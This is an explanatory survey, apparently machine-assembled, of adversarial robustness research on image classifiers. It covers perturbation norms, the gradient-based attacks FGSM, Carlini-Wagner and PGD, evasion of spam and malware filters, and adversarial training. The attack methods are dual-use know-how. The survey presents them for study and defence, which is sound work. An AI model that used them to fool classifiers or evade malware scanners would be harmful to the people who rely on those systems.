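# Adversarial robustness research since 2017: how claims about perturbed inputs are made and what they show

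## What adversarial examples are and why 2017 was a turning point

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. In the usual illustration, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. A person still sees a panda, but an image-recognition program labels it a gibbon, often with high confidence. Researchers have also found adversarial examples for audio, text and computer files. They matter most when someone has a reason to look for them, as a virus writer does when trying to evade a malware scanner.

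A model is adversarially robust if it resists adversarial examples. Nobody can test that in general, so since about 2017 researchers have mostly worked with a narrower claim, that the model gives the right answer on its test inputs and still gives it under every alteration in a stated set, called the perturbation set.

### Scores, loss and the input gradient

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one score for each class. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of a much-used test collection called CIFAR-10, is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a neural network for it turns 3,072 numbers into ten scores. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write Z(x) for these scores, which the field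 calls logits. A last step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

People read F(x)ᵢ as the probability that the input belongs to class i, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest value.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an input whose correct label is known. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. It is 0.01 if that probability is 0.99, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss by making small changes to the weights, the classifier's adjustable numbers. The direction of these changes comes from the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes.

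Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. If she shifts the pixel values along the gradient, the loss rises and the model's answer usually changes eventually. She needs to know the weights to do this, which is called white-box access.

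### Measuring the size of a change

"Slightly altered" also has to be defined numerically. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation, and four norms dominate this literature. Suppose an image has only four values and the attacker adds δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

| Norm | What it measures | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of changed values | 2 |
| l1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
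| l2 | straight-line length | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| l-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 |

The l1 and l2 norms are the cases p = 1 and p = 2 of one formula, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and l-infinity is its limit as p grows. The l0 count is not strictly a norm, but it is usually grouped with the others. The largest perturbation size that a claim covers is called its budget, written ε.

The four distances can give very different sizes for the same change. Suppose every value in a CIFAR-10 image is shifted by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale and a common limit on perturbations. The l-infinity size is 0.031, the l2 size is about 1.74, the l1 size is about 96, and the l0 size is 3,072, the maximum possible. Carlini and Wagner said that no such distance perfectly measures what people see as similar, and they used l0, l2 and l-infinity largely because earlier work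 had.

### Spam, malware and the first deep-network results

Research on adversarial examples began before 2014, the starting date many papers give. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) call that date a misconception in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of two decades of work. Dalvi and colleagues showed in 2004 that slight edits to a spam message could get it past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. In 2005 Lowd and Meek described "good word" attacks, in which the spammer queries the filter and pads the message with words typical of legitimate mail. By 2006 Barreno and colleagues had a framework that separated poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data, from evasion, where the attacker alters inputs to a trained model, as with adversarial examples.

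The modern method already appears in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper by Biggio, Corona and colleagues that was posted as a preprint in 2017. The attacker tries to minimize a classifier's "malicious" score while staying within a maximum distance of the original sample. She repeatedly takes a step down the gradient, projecting the result back to the boundary if it goes too far. The main test was malware in PDF files, which the classifiers judged by how often certain structural keywords occurred. The attack could only add objects, because adding one to a PDF is easy but removing one tends to break the file. Against a linear classifier, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough. An attacker who did not know the model but trained a substitute on 100 samples labelled by the target did only slightly worse.

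Neural networks looked much safer in that experiment, but Biggio and colleagues traced the result to flat regions of the network's score, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stalls. When they added a term that pulled the sample toward known legitimate files, the search could proceed and evasion rose. The original attack's failure was due more to its search method than to the network's robustness, and the same problem appeared more widely a few years later.

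Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the problem to deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r, measured by l2 norm, that makes the classifier assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l. For every network they studied and each sample, they found a misclassified version that was hard to tell from the original.

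Two further findings made the result hard to dismiss as a quirk. First, random noise did far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%. Second, the adversarial examples transferred between networks. Those made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a separately trained network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise (0.1) never fooled it.

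### The linearity argument

Researchers first guessed that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are highly non-linear, which leaves pockets of error between the training points. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the networks are instead too linear, and that linearity in high dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples.

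Their argument starts from a model with one score, s = w·x + b, where w is a list of n weights, one for each pixel of the input x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η = Σwᵢηᵢ. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, each term contributes at most ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches that maximum in every term by setting ηᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). If the weights have average absolute value m, the total change is εmn. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

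Numbers make the point clearer. Let the model have 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01 with mixed signs, and let the budget be 8/255.

- If the perturbation follows the signs of the weights, the score moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.
- If every pixel moves by the same amount in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel. The average change is zero and its standard deviation is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

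No single pixel contributes more than about 0.0003 in either case. The aligned perturbation has about 55 times the effect of a typical random one (55 is the square root of 3,072), and random draws will in practice never find it. This explains the gap between noise and attack that Szegedy and colleagues had measured. It also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between models, since weights that are similar in two models will mostly have the same signs. The explanation doesn't require depth or non-linearity, which fits with plain linear classifiers having the same weakness.

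Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the predicted class depends on the starting score. If s is the log-odds of the correct class in a two-class problem, an input at 0.5 (a probability of 62%) drops to −0.46 (39%), and the prediction flips. An input at 5 drops to 4.04 and is still classified correctly. The growth with n also assumes that weights do not shrink as inputs get longer, which the algebra does not guarantee.

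For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss J with respect to the input, which amounts to treating the network as linear near x. This gives the fast gradient sign method, an attack with a single step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. On a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, the method is exact, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a neural network for all ten digits, the same ε produced an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Perturbations of this size are plainly visible, but the authors argued that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so a person can still read the digit. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 on preprocessed images, the error rate was 87.15%.

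They also tried to fix the problem through training. A network trained with random noise of size ε still misclassified 86.2% of the fast-gradient examples, about what the algebra predicts. Training on fast-gradient examples instead cut the error rate to 17.9%.

The frequent success of a single linear step is decent evidence that the linear picture is useful, but weaker evidence that it is true of deep networks. Many deep networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the larger of their input and zero, so the whole network is linear within each of a great many small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed where those regions begin and end along a line. The linear hypothesis implies that an image and its fast-gradient version share a region, but they did not, and the network was less linear along the line between them than along a line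 in a random direction. The linear account is therefore best read as a proof for linear models and a rough guide for deep ones. Later explanations start elsewhere, such as from the data.

### What changed in 2017

By 2016 the leading defence was defensive distillation, from Papernot and colleagues. The defender first trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. A second network with the same architecture is then trained on the first one's output probabilities, again at temperature T, and deployed with T set back to 1. This cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%.

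Carlini and Wagner, whose paper appeared as a preprint in August 2016 and in print in 2017, brought the attack success rate back to 100%. They first worked out why the older attacks had failed. Training at a high temperature makes the network produce much larger logits. Their average l1 norm was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. At T = 1 the softmax of such large logits is almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, and the gradient becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. Several of the older attacks needed that gradient to find adversarial examples, so they failed even though the examples still existed.

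Their own l2 attack avoids the softmax. For a target class t it searches for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x+δ)ᵢ − Z(x+δ)ₜ , 0 )

The second term is the amount by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the target's, and it is zero once the target has the highest logit. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to success relative to keeping the change small. The attack minimises the sum by taking many small steps from several starting points. On undefended networks, too, the l0 and l2 attacks needed only between a tenth and half of the distortion of the best earlier ones. Much of this was foreseeable, because Carlini and Wagner had already defeated defensive distillation on 96.4% of MNIST images in a short paper from July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, mainly by shrinking the inputs to the softmax before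 running a standard attack.

The 0.5% figure reflected the weakness of the attacks. Any robustness figure obtained by attacking a model is open to the same doubt, because a better attack can only lower it. Carlini and Wagner wrote that one can either attack a model to get an upper bound on its robustness or prove a lower bound, which is sounder but much harder.

Work on both sides of that division developed within the year. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) stated robustness as a worst-case optimisation problem. The goal is to find weights that keep the average loss low even when an adversary first chooses the most harmful perturbation in the set for each input. This covers every attack within the set, including those not yet devised.

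Two papers from 2017 offered proofs of robustness. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues built a solver that could prove that no small perturbation of certain inputs would change the advice given by small networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter enclosed all the outputs a network could produce under a set of allowed perturbations in a simpler convex shape, and used that shape to compute a guaranteed limit on the error those perturbations could cause.

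Publication grew quickly. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cited a conservative estimate that the number of adversarial robustness papers on the arXiv preprint server would probably exceed 8,000 by 2024, though the count depends on how broadly the topic is defined. The 2026 survey by Tekeste and colleagues lists 253 references, about 3% of that number. Mangal and colleagues also said that the effect of this work on practice was unclear, since companies were deploying models that remained open to attack and few had adopted defences that come with a proof.

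## The parts of a robustness claim

A full robustness claim includes the model, the input distribution, the set of allowed perturbations and their maximum size, the attacker's knowledge and goal, the accuracy the model keeps, and the method used to show that it does. Changing any part makes it a different claim, usually with a different number. Authors rarely state all the parts in one place. Some appear in a table heading, and others follow from conventions that a newcomer won't know.

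### A leaderboard entry and an abstract

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that scores models from many papers with the same attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 of the leaderboard's models, all trained on perturbed inputs. The most robust of the 98 on the main CIFAR-10 list was a 2024 network from Amini and colleagues. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, was 93.6%. Its robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set, was 75.28% as measured by the attacks, which may have missed perturbations that cause errors.

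| Part of the claim | What the entry gives | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a large image network | what the same network would score after ordinary training |
| Inputs | the standard CIFAR-10 test set | accuracy on photographs from another source |
| Perturbation set | all changes inside an l-infinity ball | the effect of rotations, stickers or large changes to a few pixels |
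| Budget | 8/255 | accuracy at 6/255 or 10/255 |
| Attacker | knows the whole model; any wrong answer counts as success | how much worse a less informed attacker would do |
| Accuracy | 93.6% clean, 75.28% robust | which images and classes fail |
| Method | AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks | how far a better attack would lower the figure |

The two accuracies are 18.3 points apart, so the attacks found a permitted change that fools the network on about one in five of the images it otherwise gets right. The test set has 10,000 images, so the sampling error of the robust accuracy is about 0.8 points either way. Bunzel's main complaint about the top row of the table is that authors rarely report an ordinary model's accuracy next to a robust model's. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reached 99.50%, 5.9 points more than this one.

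Measured robustness can depend as much on the attack as on the model. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for several classifiers on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, at a budget of 4/255. One network had 48.4% accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard step-by-step search for a harmful perturbation, but only 42.4% under AutoAttack. Another scored 46.0% and 43.1%, so the ranking of the two networks depends on the attack. With 1,000 images, their 0.7-point difference under AutoAttack could easily be due to chance. The first network's six-point drop is harder to attribute to chance because both attacks used the same images.

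Abstracts tend to give less detail than leaderboard entries. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a network with proofs of robustness, and its abstract reports a gain in certified accuracy on ImageNet of "up to +8% at ε=1" over earlier models of its type. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and provably continues to classify correctly after any change within the budget. The abstract gives neither the norm nor the accuracy itself, and it is unclear whether 8% means percentage points. Readers can rule out l-infinity, because with pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of size 1 can turn any image into any other. The abstract also doesn't specify an attacker, but it doesn't need to, because a proof covers every perturbation within the budget.

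A caption in *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), a paper on a new defence, makes a nearly complete robustness claim. It gives the dataset (CIFAR-10), the norms and budgets (l-infinity 8/255 and l2 0.5), and the type of attacker ("adaptive white-box", meaning the attack uses full knowledge of the model and is tailored to the defence). The text adds the attack method, which was to run two attacks and report whichever did more damage.

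### What the attacker knows and wants

The threat model consists of the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, which is enough for someone trying to evade a watchlist. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer, such as identifying the attacker's face as that of a certain employee. Every successful targeted attack also counts as a successful untargeted one, so a model that withstands all untargeted attacks withstands all targeted ones. The headings on RobustBench accordingly include the word "Untargeted" beside the norm and the budget.

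An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access to black-box access, where she can only submit inputs and see the answers. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) makes finer distinctions between attackers, based on whether they have access to the model, the true labels and the distribution of inputs, whether they have a full description of each or can only query it, and whether they have unlimited computing time.

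An attacker's knowledge of the model affects estimates of robust accuracy that come from attacks, but not robust accuracy itself, which depends only on whether a harmful perturbation exists. A claim that holds against every white-box attacker also holds against attackers who know less. If the weights leak, a claim tested only against black-box attackers may fail.

Black-box access can also turn into white-box access. Diochnos and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "yes" only if every feature on a secret list is present. An attacker starts with every feature switched on and switches them off one at a time. Each "no" reveals one item on the list, so with n features she knows the whole classifier after n queries. Neural networks are much harder to reconstruct, but a rough substitute can be enough for an attack, as in the malware experiment by Biggio and colleagues. Croce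 and colleagues therefore seem right to assume an attacker who knows everything about the model.

### The average worst case and the smallest harmful change

The usual way to turn robustness into one number is adversarial risk, the expected maximum loss over the perturbation set:

R(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the model, x an input with correct label y, Δ the perturbation set and L the loss. The risk is the loss under the most harmful permitted perturbation of each input, averaged over inputs. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the share of inputs that some permitted perturbation can make the model misclassify, and robust accuracy is 1 minus that share. Using cross-entropy as L gives a smoother quantity, which is more useful for training.

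The maximum distinguishes this from ordinary noise testing. Croce and colleagues also run leaderboards for common corruptions, which imitate natural damage to images, and score models by their average accuracy across corruption types and severities. A model can do well on such an average even when every input has a small harmful perturbation, as the linear example in the previous section showed.

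Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard for norm balls even with a single-layer network, meaning no known method solves all cases in reasonable time. An attack may miss the worst perturbation, so attack results give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

The alternative is to fix no budget and ask for the smallest change that alters the class:

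r(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : the class of x + δ differs from the class of x }

Szegedy et al. and Carlini and Wagner both built their attacks around this minimum-distance formulation. Researchers who use it usually report the mean or median of r(x) over a test set. These distances also determine robust accuracy at any budget ε, which is the share of images with r(x) greater than ε, counting r(x) as zero for images the model misclassifies without perturbation. Robust accuracy falls as ε grows, and the area under its curve against ε is the mean of r(x).

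Models can differ on one of these numbers without differing on the other. Suppose we test three models on the same five images, and the smallest changes that cause errors are as follows, in units of 1/255.

| Model | r(x) for the five images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 10/255 | Mean r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3, 9, 9, 9 | 60% | 0% | 6/255 |
| B | 0, 7, 9, 20, 24 | 60% | 40% | 12/255 |
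| C | 0, 1, 1, 29, 29 | 40% | 40% | 12/255 |

A and B look equally good at the customary budget, but a slightly larger budget breaks A completely. B and C have the same mean distance, even though tiny changes break two of C's images and a third image is misclassified without any change. The whole curve is more informative than either number, but leaderboards need a single number to rank models, and most use robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

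### Three meanings of a successful attack

The formula for r(x) compares the model's answer after the change with its answer before. The formula for adversarial risk compares it with the correct label of the original input. Diochnos and colleagues found both in the literature along with a third, and showed that they can lead to very different conclusions. Write h for the model, c for the true labelling, x for the original input and x′ for the altered one. An attack succeeds

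- under the prediction-change definition if h(x′) ≠ h(x);
- under the corrupted-instance definition if h(x′) ≠ c(x);
- under the error-region definition if h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

They can give different results even for a small spam filter. Suppose a message is spam if it contains both "prize" and "transfer", but the filter has wrongly learned to require "urgent" as well. The attacker may add or remove one word.

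| Words before | Words after | True label | Filter's answer | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize, transfer, urgent | prize, transfer | spam → spam | spam → legitimate | success | success | success |
| prize, transfer, urgent | transfer, urgent | spam → legitimate | spam → legitimate | success | success | failure |
| prize, transfer | prize, transfer, urgent | spam → spam | legitimate → spam | success | failure | failure |
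| prize, transfer | transfer | spam → legitimate | legitimate → legitimate | failure | success | failure |

Removing "urgent" from the full message is a successful attack under every definition. If the attacker removes "prize" instead, the message is no longer spam and the filter correctly lets it through, but this is still a successful attack under two of the definitions. Adding "urgent" to a spam message that the filter had missed corrects the filter's mistake, yet it is a successful attack under the prediction-change definition.

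A perfect classifier has no error region, so its error-region risk is zero at any perturbation budget. Under the other two definitions it can count as non-robust, because its prediction changes wherever the correct label does. A classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust under the prediction-change definition, however often it is wrong.

Diochnos and colleagues measured the disagreement on rules like the spam filter's, with inputs drawn uniformly from all on/off combinations of features. If the learned rule requires k features, an attacker has to flip k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ of them on average to change the prediction. Causing a real error takes on average at most one more flip than the number of features in the shorter of the two rules, the learned one and the true one. If the learned rule has 100 features and the true one has 5, changing the prediction takes 50 flips on average,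 while causing an error takes at most 6. The model would look at least eight times as robust as it is if judged by prediction changes. Find-S, a standard learning algorithm that starts with every feature in the rule and drops those that the training data contradict, tends to produce such overlong rules.

For these reasons they recommend the error-region definition. It requires knowing the true label of each altered input, however, and nobody relabels millions of perturbed images. Image researchers mostly use the corrupted-instance definition, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) do in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, and assume that no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. Under that assumption, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree, and the prediction-change definition agrees with both on inputs that the model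 originally classified correctly. The assumption is reasonable as long as the budget is small, though whether a norm can track changes of meaning at all is a separate problem.

### Local and global robustness

A claim can concern a single input or all possible inputs. Mangal and colleagues call a model F locally robust at x, for a budget ε, if

for all x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x)

This formula does not include the true label, so a model can be locally robust at an input it misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the fraction of test inputs at which the model is both correct and locally robust.

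A model can be locally robust at every possible input only if it gives every input the same answer, which would make it useless. A photograph of a cat can be blended into one of a dog in steps smaller than ε. If the answer may not change within any step, it cannot change over the whole series, so the model labels the dog a cat. The same argument works for any two images.

A workable global definition therefore lets the model abstain. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write it as

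for all x₁, x₂: ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε implies F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F(x₁) = ⊥, or F(x₂) = ⊥

where ⊥ means that the model declines to answer. Instead of a thin line between two classes there is now a strip in which the model abstains, and the strip has to be wide enough that no permitted perturbation can jump across it. With a single input value and a class boundary at 0, it is enough to abstain from −ε/2 to ε/2.

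The global property covers inputs that nobody has tested, while local results on a test set support only statistical conclusions about them. But an attacker can still push an ordinary input into the strip where the model abstains, which may be all she wants if the system has to respond to everyone. A model that always abstains also satisfies the definition. A global claim is therefore informative only together with the model's accuracy and the share of ordinary inputs on which it abstains.

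### Where the customary budgets come from

Four budgets recur in the literature: l-infinity 0.3 on MNIST, l-infinity 8/255 and l2 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and l-infinity 4/255 on ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 and 8/255 in their 2017 experiments and released the trained models. According to Croce and colleagues, it became common to test new attacks on those models and on two later models from Zhang and colleagues, which gave other researchers a reason to keep the same budgets.

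The case for 0.3 rests on what MNIST looks like. Goodfellow and colleagues had already defended a budget of 0.25 on the ground that the pixels are essentially ink or no ink. At 0.3 a black pixel with value 0 can rise to 0.3 at most, and a white one with value 1 can fall to 0.7 at least. A person can still read the digit, and so can a program that rounds every pixel to the nearer of black and white. (This also makes MNIST an unusually easy test, because rounding removes nearly the whole perturbation.)

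If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, no classifier can have more than 10% robust accuracy on any set of images with ten equally common classes. The attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the classifier has to give that grey image a single label.

Photographs have no such two-valued structure, so their budgets needed a different argument. Mangal and colleagues say that small norm balls were originally meant to keep changes imperceptible to people. Croce and colleagues use a looser test, that the true label should stay the same for every image in the ball. They refer to thresholds "established in the literature" for the sizes of the budgets.

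That test can rule out budgets that are too large, but it cannot single out 8/255, since 6/255 would also pass and 10/255 probably would. The exact values are best seen as conventions that make papers comparable, and none of the four comes from a study of what real attackers can or can't do. Some entries depart slightly from them. A 2020 version of RobustBench marks six of its CIFAR-10 entries as using 0.031, about 7.9/255. The difference is too small to matter much, but it shows that people copied a rounded number rather than deriving one.

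ImageNet's budget of 4/255 per value is half of CIFAR-10's 8/255, but it applies to far more values, so the smaller budget does not make the test half as demanding. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. If every value moves by the full budget, the l2 length of the change is about 6.1 for ImageNet and 1.74 for CIFAR-10.

### Converting between norms

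A guarantee in one norm implies a guarantee in every other norm, but often a very weak one. On a CIFAR-10 image, the longest perturbation within an l-infinity budget of 8/255 changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, so its l2 length is √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. An l2 guarantee would have to reach that length to cover the whole l-infinity set, but the customary l2 budget is 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255, which is the largest l-infinity budget that an l2 guarantee of 0.5 covers completely.

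An l-infinity guarantee transfers even less well to l2 perturbations. An l2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single value by half the brightness range, about sixteen times what l-infinity 8/255 permits. A guarantee at l-infinity 8/255 therefore covers l2 perturbations only up to length 0.031, and neither of the two customary perturbation sets for CIFAR-10 contains the other.

The general rule follows from how the norms of a perturbation with d entries compare. For p < q,

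‖δ‖_q ≤ ‖δ‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖δ‖_q

The left side is an equality when only one entry is non-zero, and the right side when all entries have the same size. A guarantee of radius r_p in the p-norm therefore covers every perturbation in the q-norm up to

r_q = min( d^(1/q − 1/p), 1 ) · r_p

Cullen and colleagues prove this as Theorem 2 of their paper, with 1/∞ counted as zero. They word it in terms of attacks that "exist" beyond r_q, but strictly the guarantee just stops there, and a harmful perturbation may or may not lie outside it. For 3,072 values the rule gives:

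| Guarantee | Covers l1 up to | Covers l2 up to | Covers l-infinity up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |
| l2 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| l2 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 8/255 |

Bunzel describes l2 0.5 as a weaker threat than l-infinity 8/255. The leaderboard averages are consistent with this, with a mean robust accuracy of 76.36% under the l2 budget and 53.44% under the l-infinity one, but they cover different models, 20 for l2 and 98 for l-infinity. Neither budget allows every perturbation that the other does, so which attack does more harm depends on the model. For the linear model from the previous section, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the best l-infinity attack moves the score by 0.96 and the best l2 attack moves it by 0.5 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.28. If the model relied on a single pixel instead, the l2 attack would be about sixteen times as strong as the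 l-infinity one. Trained image networks spread their sensitivity over many pixels, which probably explains why they are more accurate under the l2 budget.

As inputs grow, the same l2 radius guarantees robustness to smaller l-infinity changes. If the ε = 1 in the abstract by Hu and colleagues is an l2 radius, and the images have the usual 150,528 values, the guarantee covers l-infinity changes only up to about 0.66/255. That is less than one brightness step and about a sixth of the usual ImageNet budget.

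## Adversarial training: preparing a model for the worst perturbation

Adversarial training lowers a model's average loss on altered copies of its training inputs, whereas ordinary training uses the inputs themselves. At every step, the trainer chooses new alterations to raise the current model's loss as much as possible. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with single-step perturbations. Mądry and colleagues introduced a version in 2017 that Mangal and colleagues consider, together with a 2019 variant called TRADES, the foundation for probably hundreds of later methods.

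### The min-max problem

The aim is to find the weights θ with the lowest adversarial risk, written here as ρ(θ):

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, L is the loss on an input x with correct label y, and Δ is the set of permitted perturbations δ. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful δ for fixed weights, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing those weights. Because the attacker moves second and knows the weights, a low ρ limits what any attack within Δ can do.

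A network that misclassifies an input gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.5, so its cross-entropy loss there is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If ρ, the average worst-case loss, is 0.069, at most 10% of inputs can have a permitted perturbation that causes an error. In practice, trainers have to use the most harmful perturbation that a search finds, which may not be the worst one, so the guarantee no longer holds.

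### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The search that Mądry and colleagues used is projected gradient descent (PGD), a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. For an l-infinity budget ε it works like this:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every value in the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image. Move every value by a fixed step α, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative.
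3. Pull any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

With Π for the projection, one round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

For CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 brightness scale. Suppose one value in the image is 100, so it must stay between 92 and 108, and the random start puts it at 103.

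| Step | Sign of the gradient | After the move | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 3 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 4 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 5 | − | 106 | 106 |

The value reaches its limit on the third step and stays there until the gradient changes sign, which can happen because the other 3,071 values are also changing. A value that starts at 100 needs four steps to reach the limit, and one that starts at the opposite edge needs eight. The size of the gradient has no effect, so a value that barely influences the loss moves as far as one that strongly influences it.

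PGD can stop at a local maximum, a perturbation that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the set. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and that a network trained against PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that gradient search could still miss an isolated, much worse perturbation.

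### Why training on the worst case should work

In each training step, the trainer perturbs a batch of images with PGD and then updates the weights as if the perturbed images were ordinary data. This update does not account for how the worst perturbation changes when the weights change.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, explains why this can be harmless. Write φ(θ) for the maximum loss on one image. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

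∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation, δ*. A very small change in the weights may shift δ*, but this shift has no first-order effect on the loss because δ* already maximizes it.

Neural networks do not fully meet these conditions. The loss is not differentiable where a rectified linear unit switches on or off, though training almost never lands exactly on such a point. PGD also finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the update still reduces the loss against an attacker confined to that region, but real attackers can search outside it.

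The remaining problem is that perturbations can tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues state a corollary that the update lowers the worst-case loss whichever maximum the search returns, but this holds in general only if the maximum is unique. For example, if a model has one weight θ and two possible perturbations with losses 1 + θ and 1 − θ, the worst-case loss is 1 + |θ|. At θ = 0 the two perturbations are equally bad, and a step that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other, so the worst-case loss rises. One would expect near-ties in practice, because the same paper reports many distant maxima with similar losses. The method has better support from the paper's experiments, in which the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training.

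### The first robust networks

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly. Its accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40 PGD steps and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active. Each acted as a threshold that removed faint pixel values, much like the rounding that makes MNIST an easy test. Building such thresholds in by hand did not make a network robust, since PGD still fooled it on every test image.

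CIFAR-10 was harder. The results below are for their wide network at a budget of 8/255.

| Trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a one-step attack | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| one-step adversarial examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

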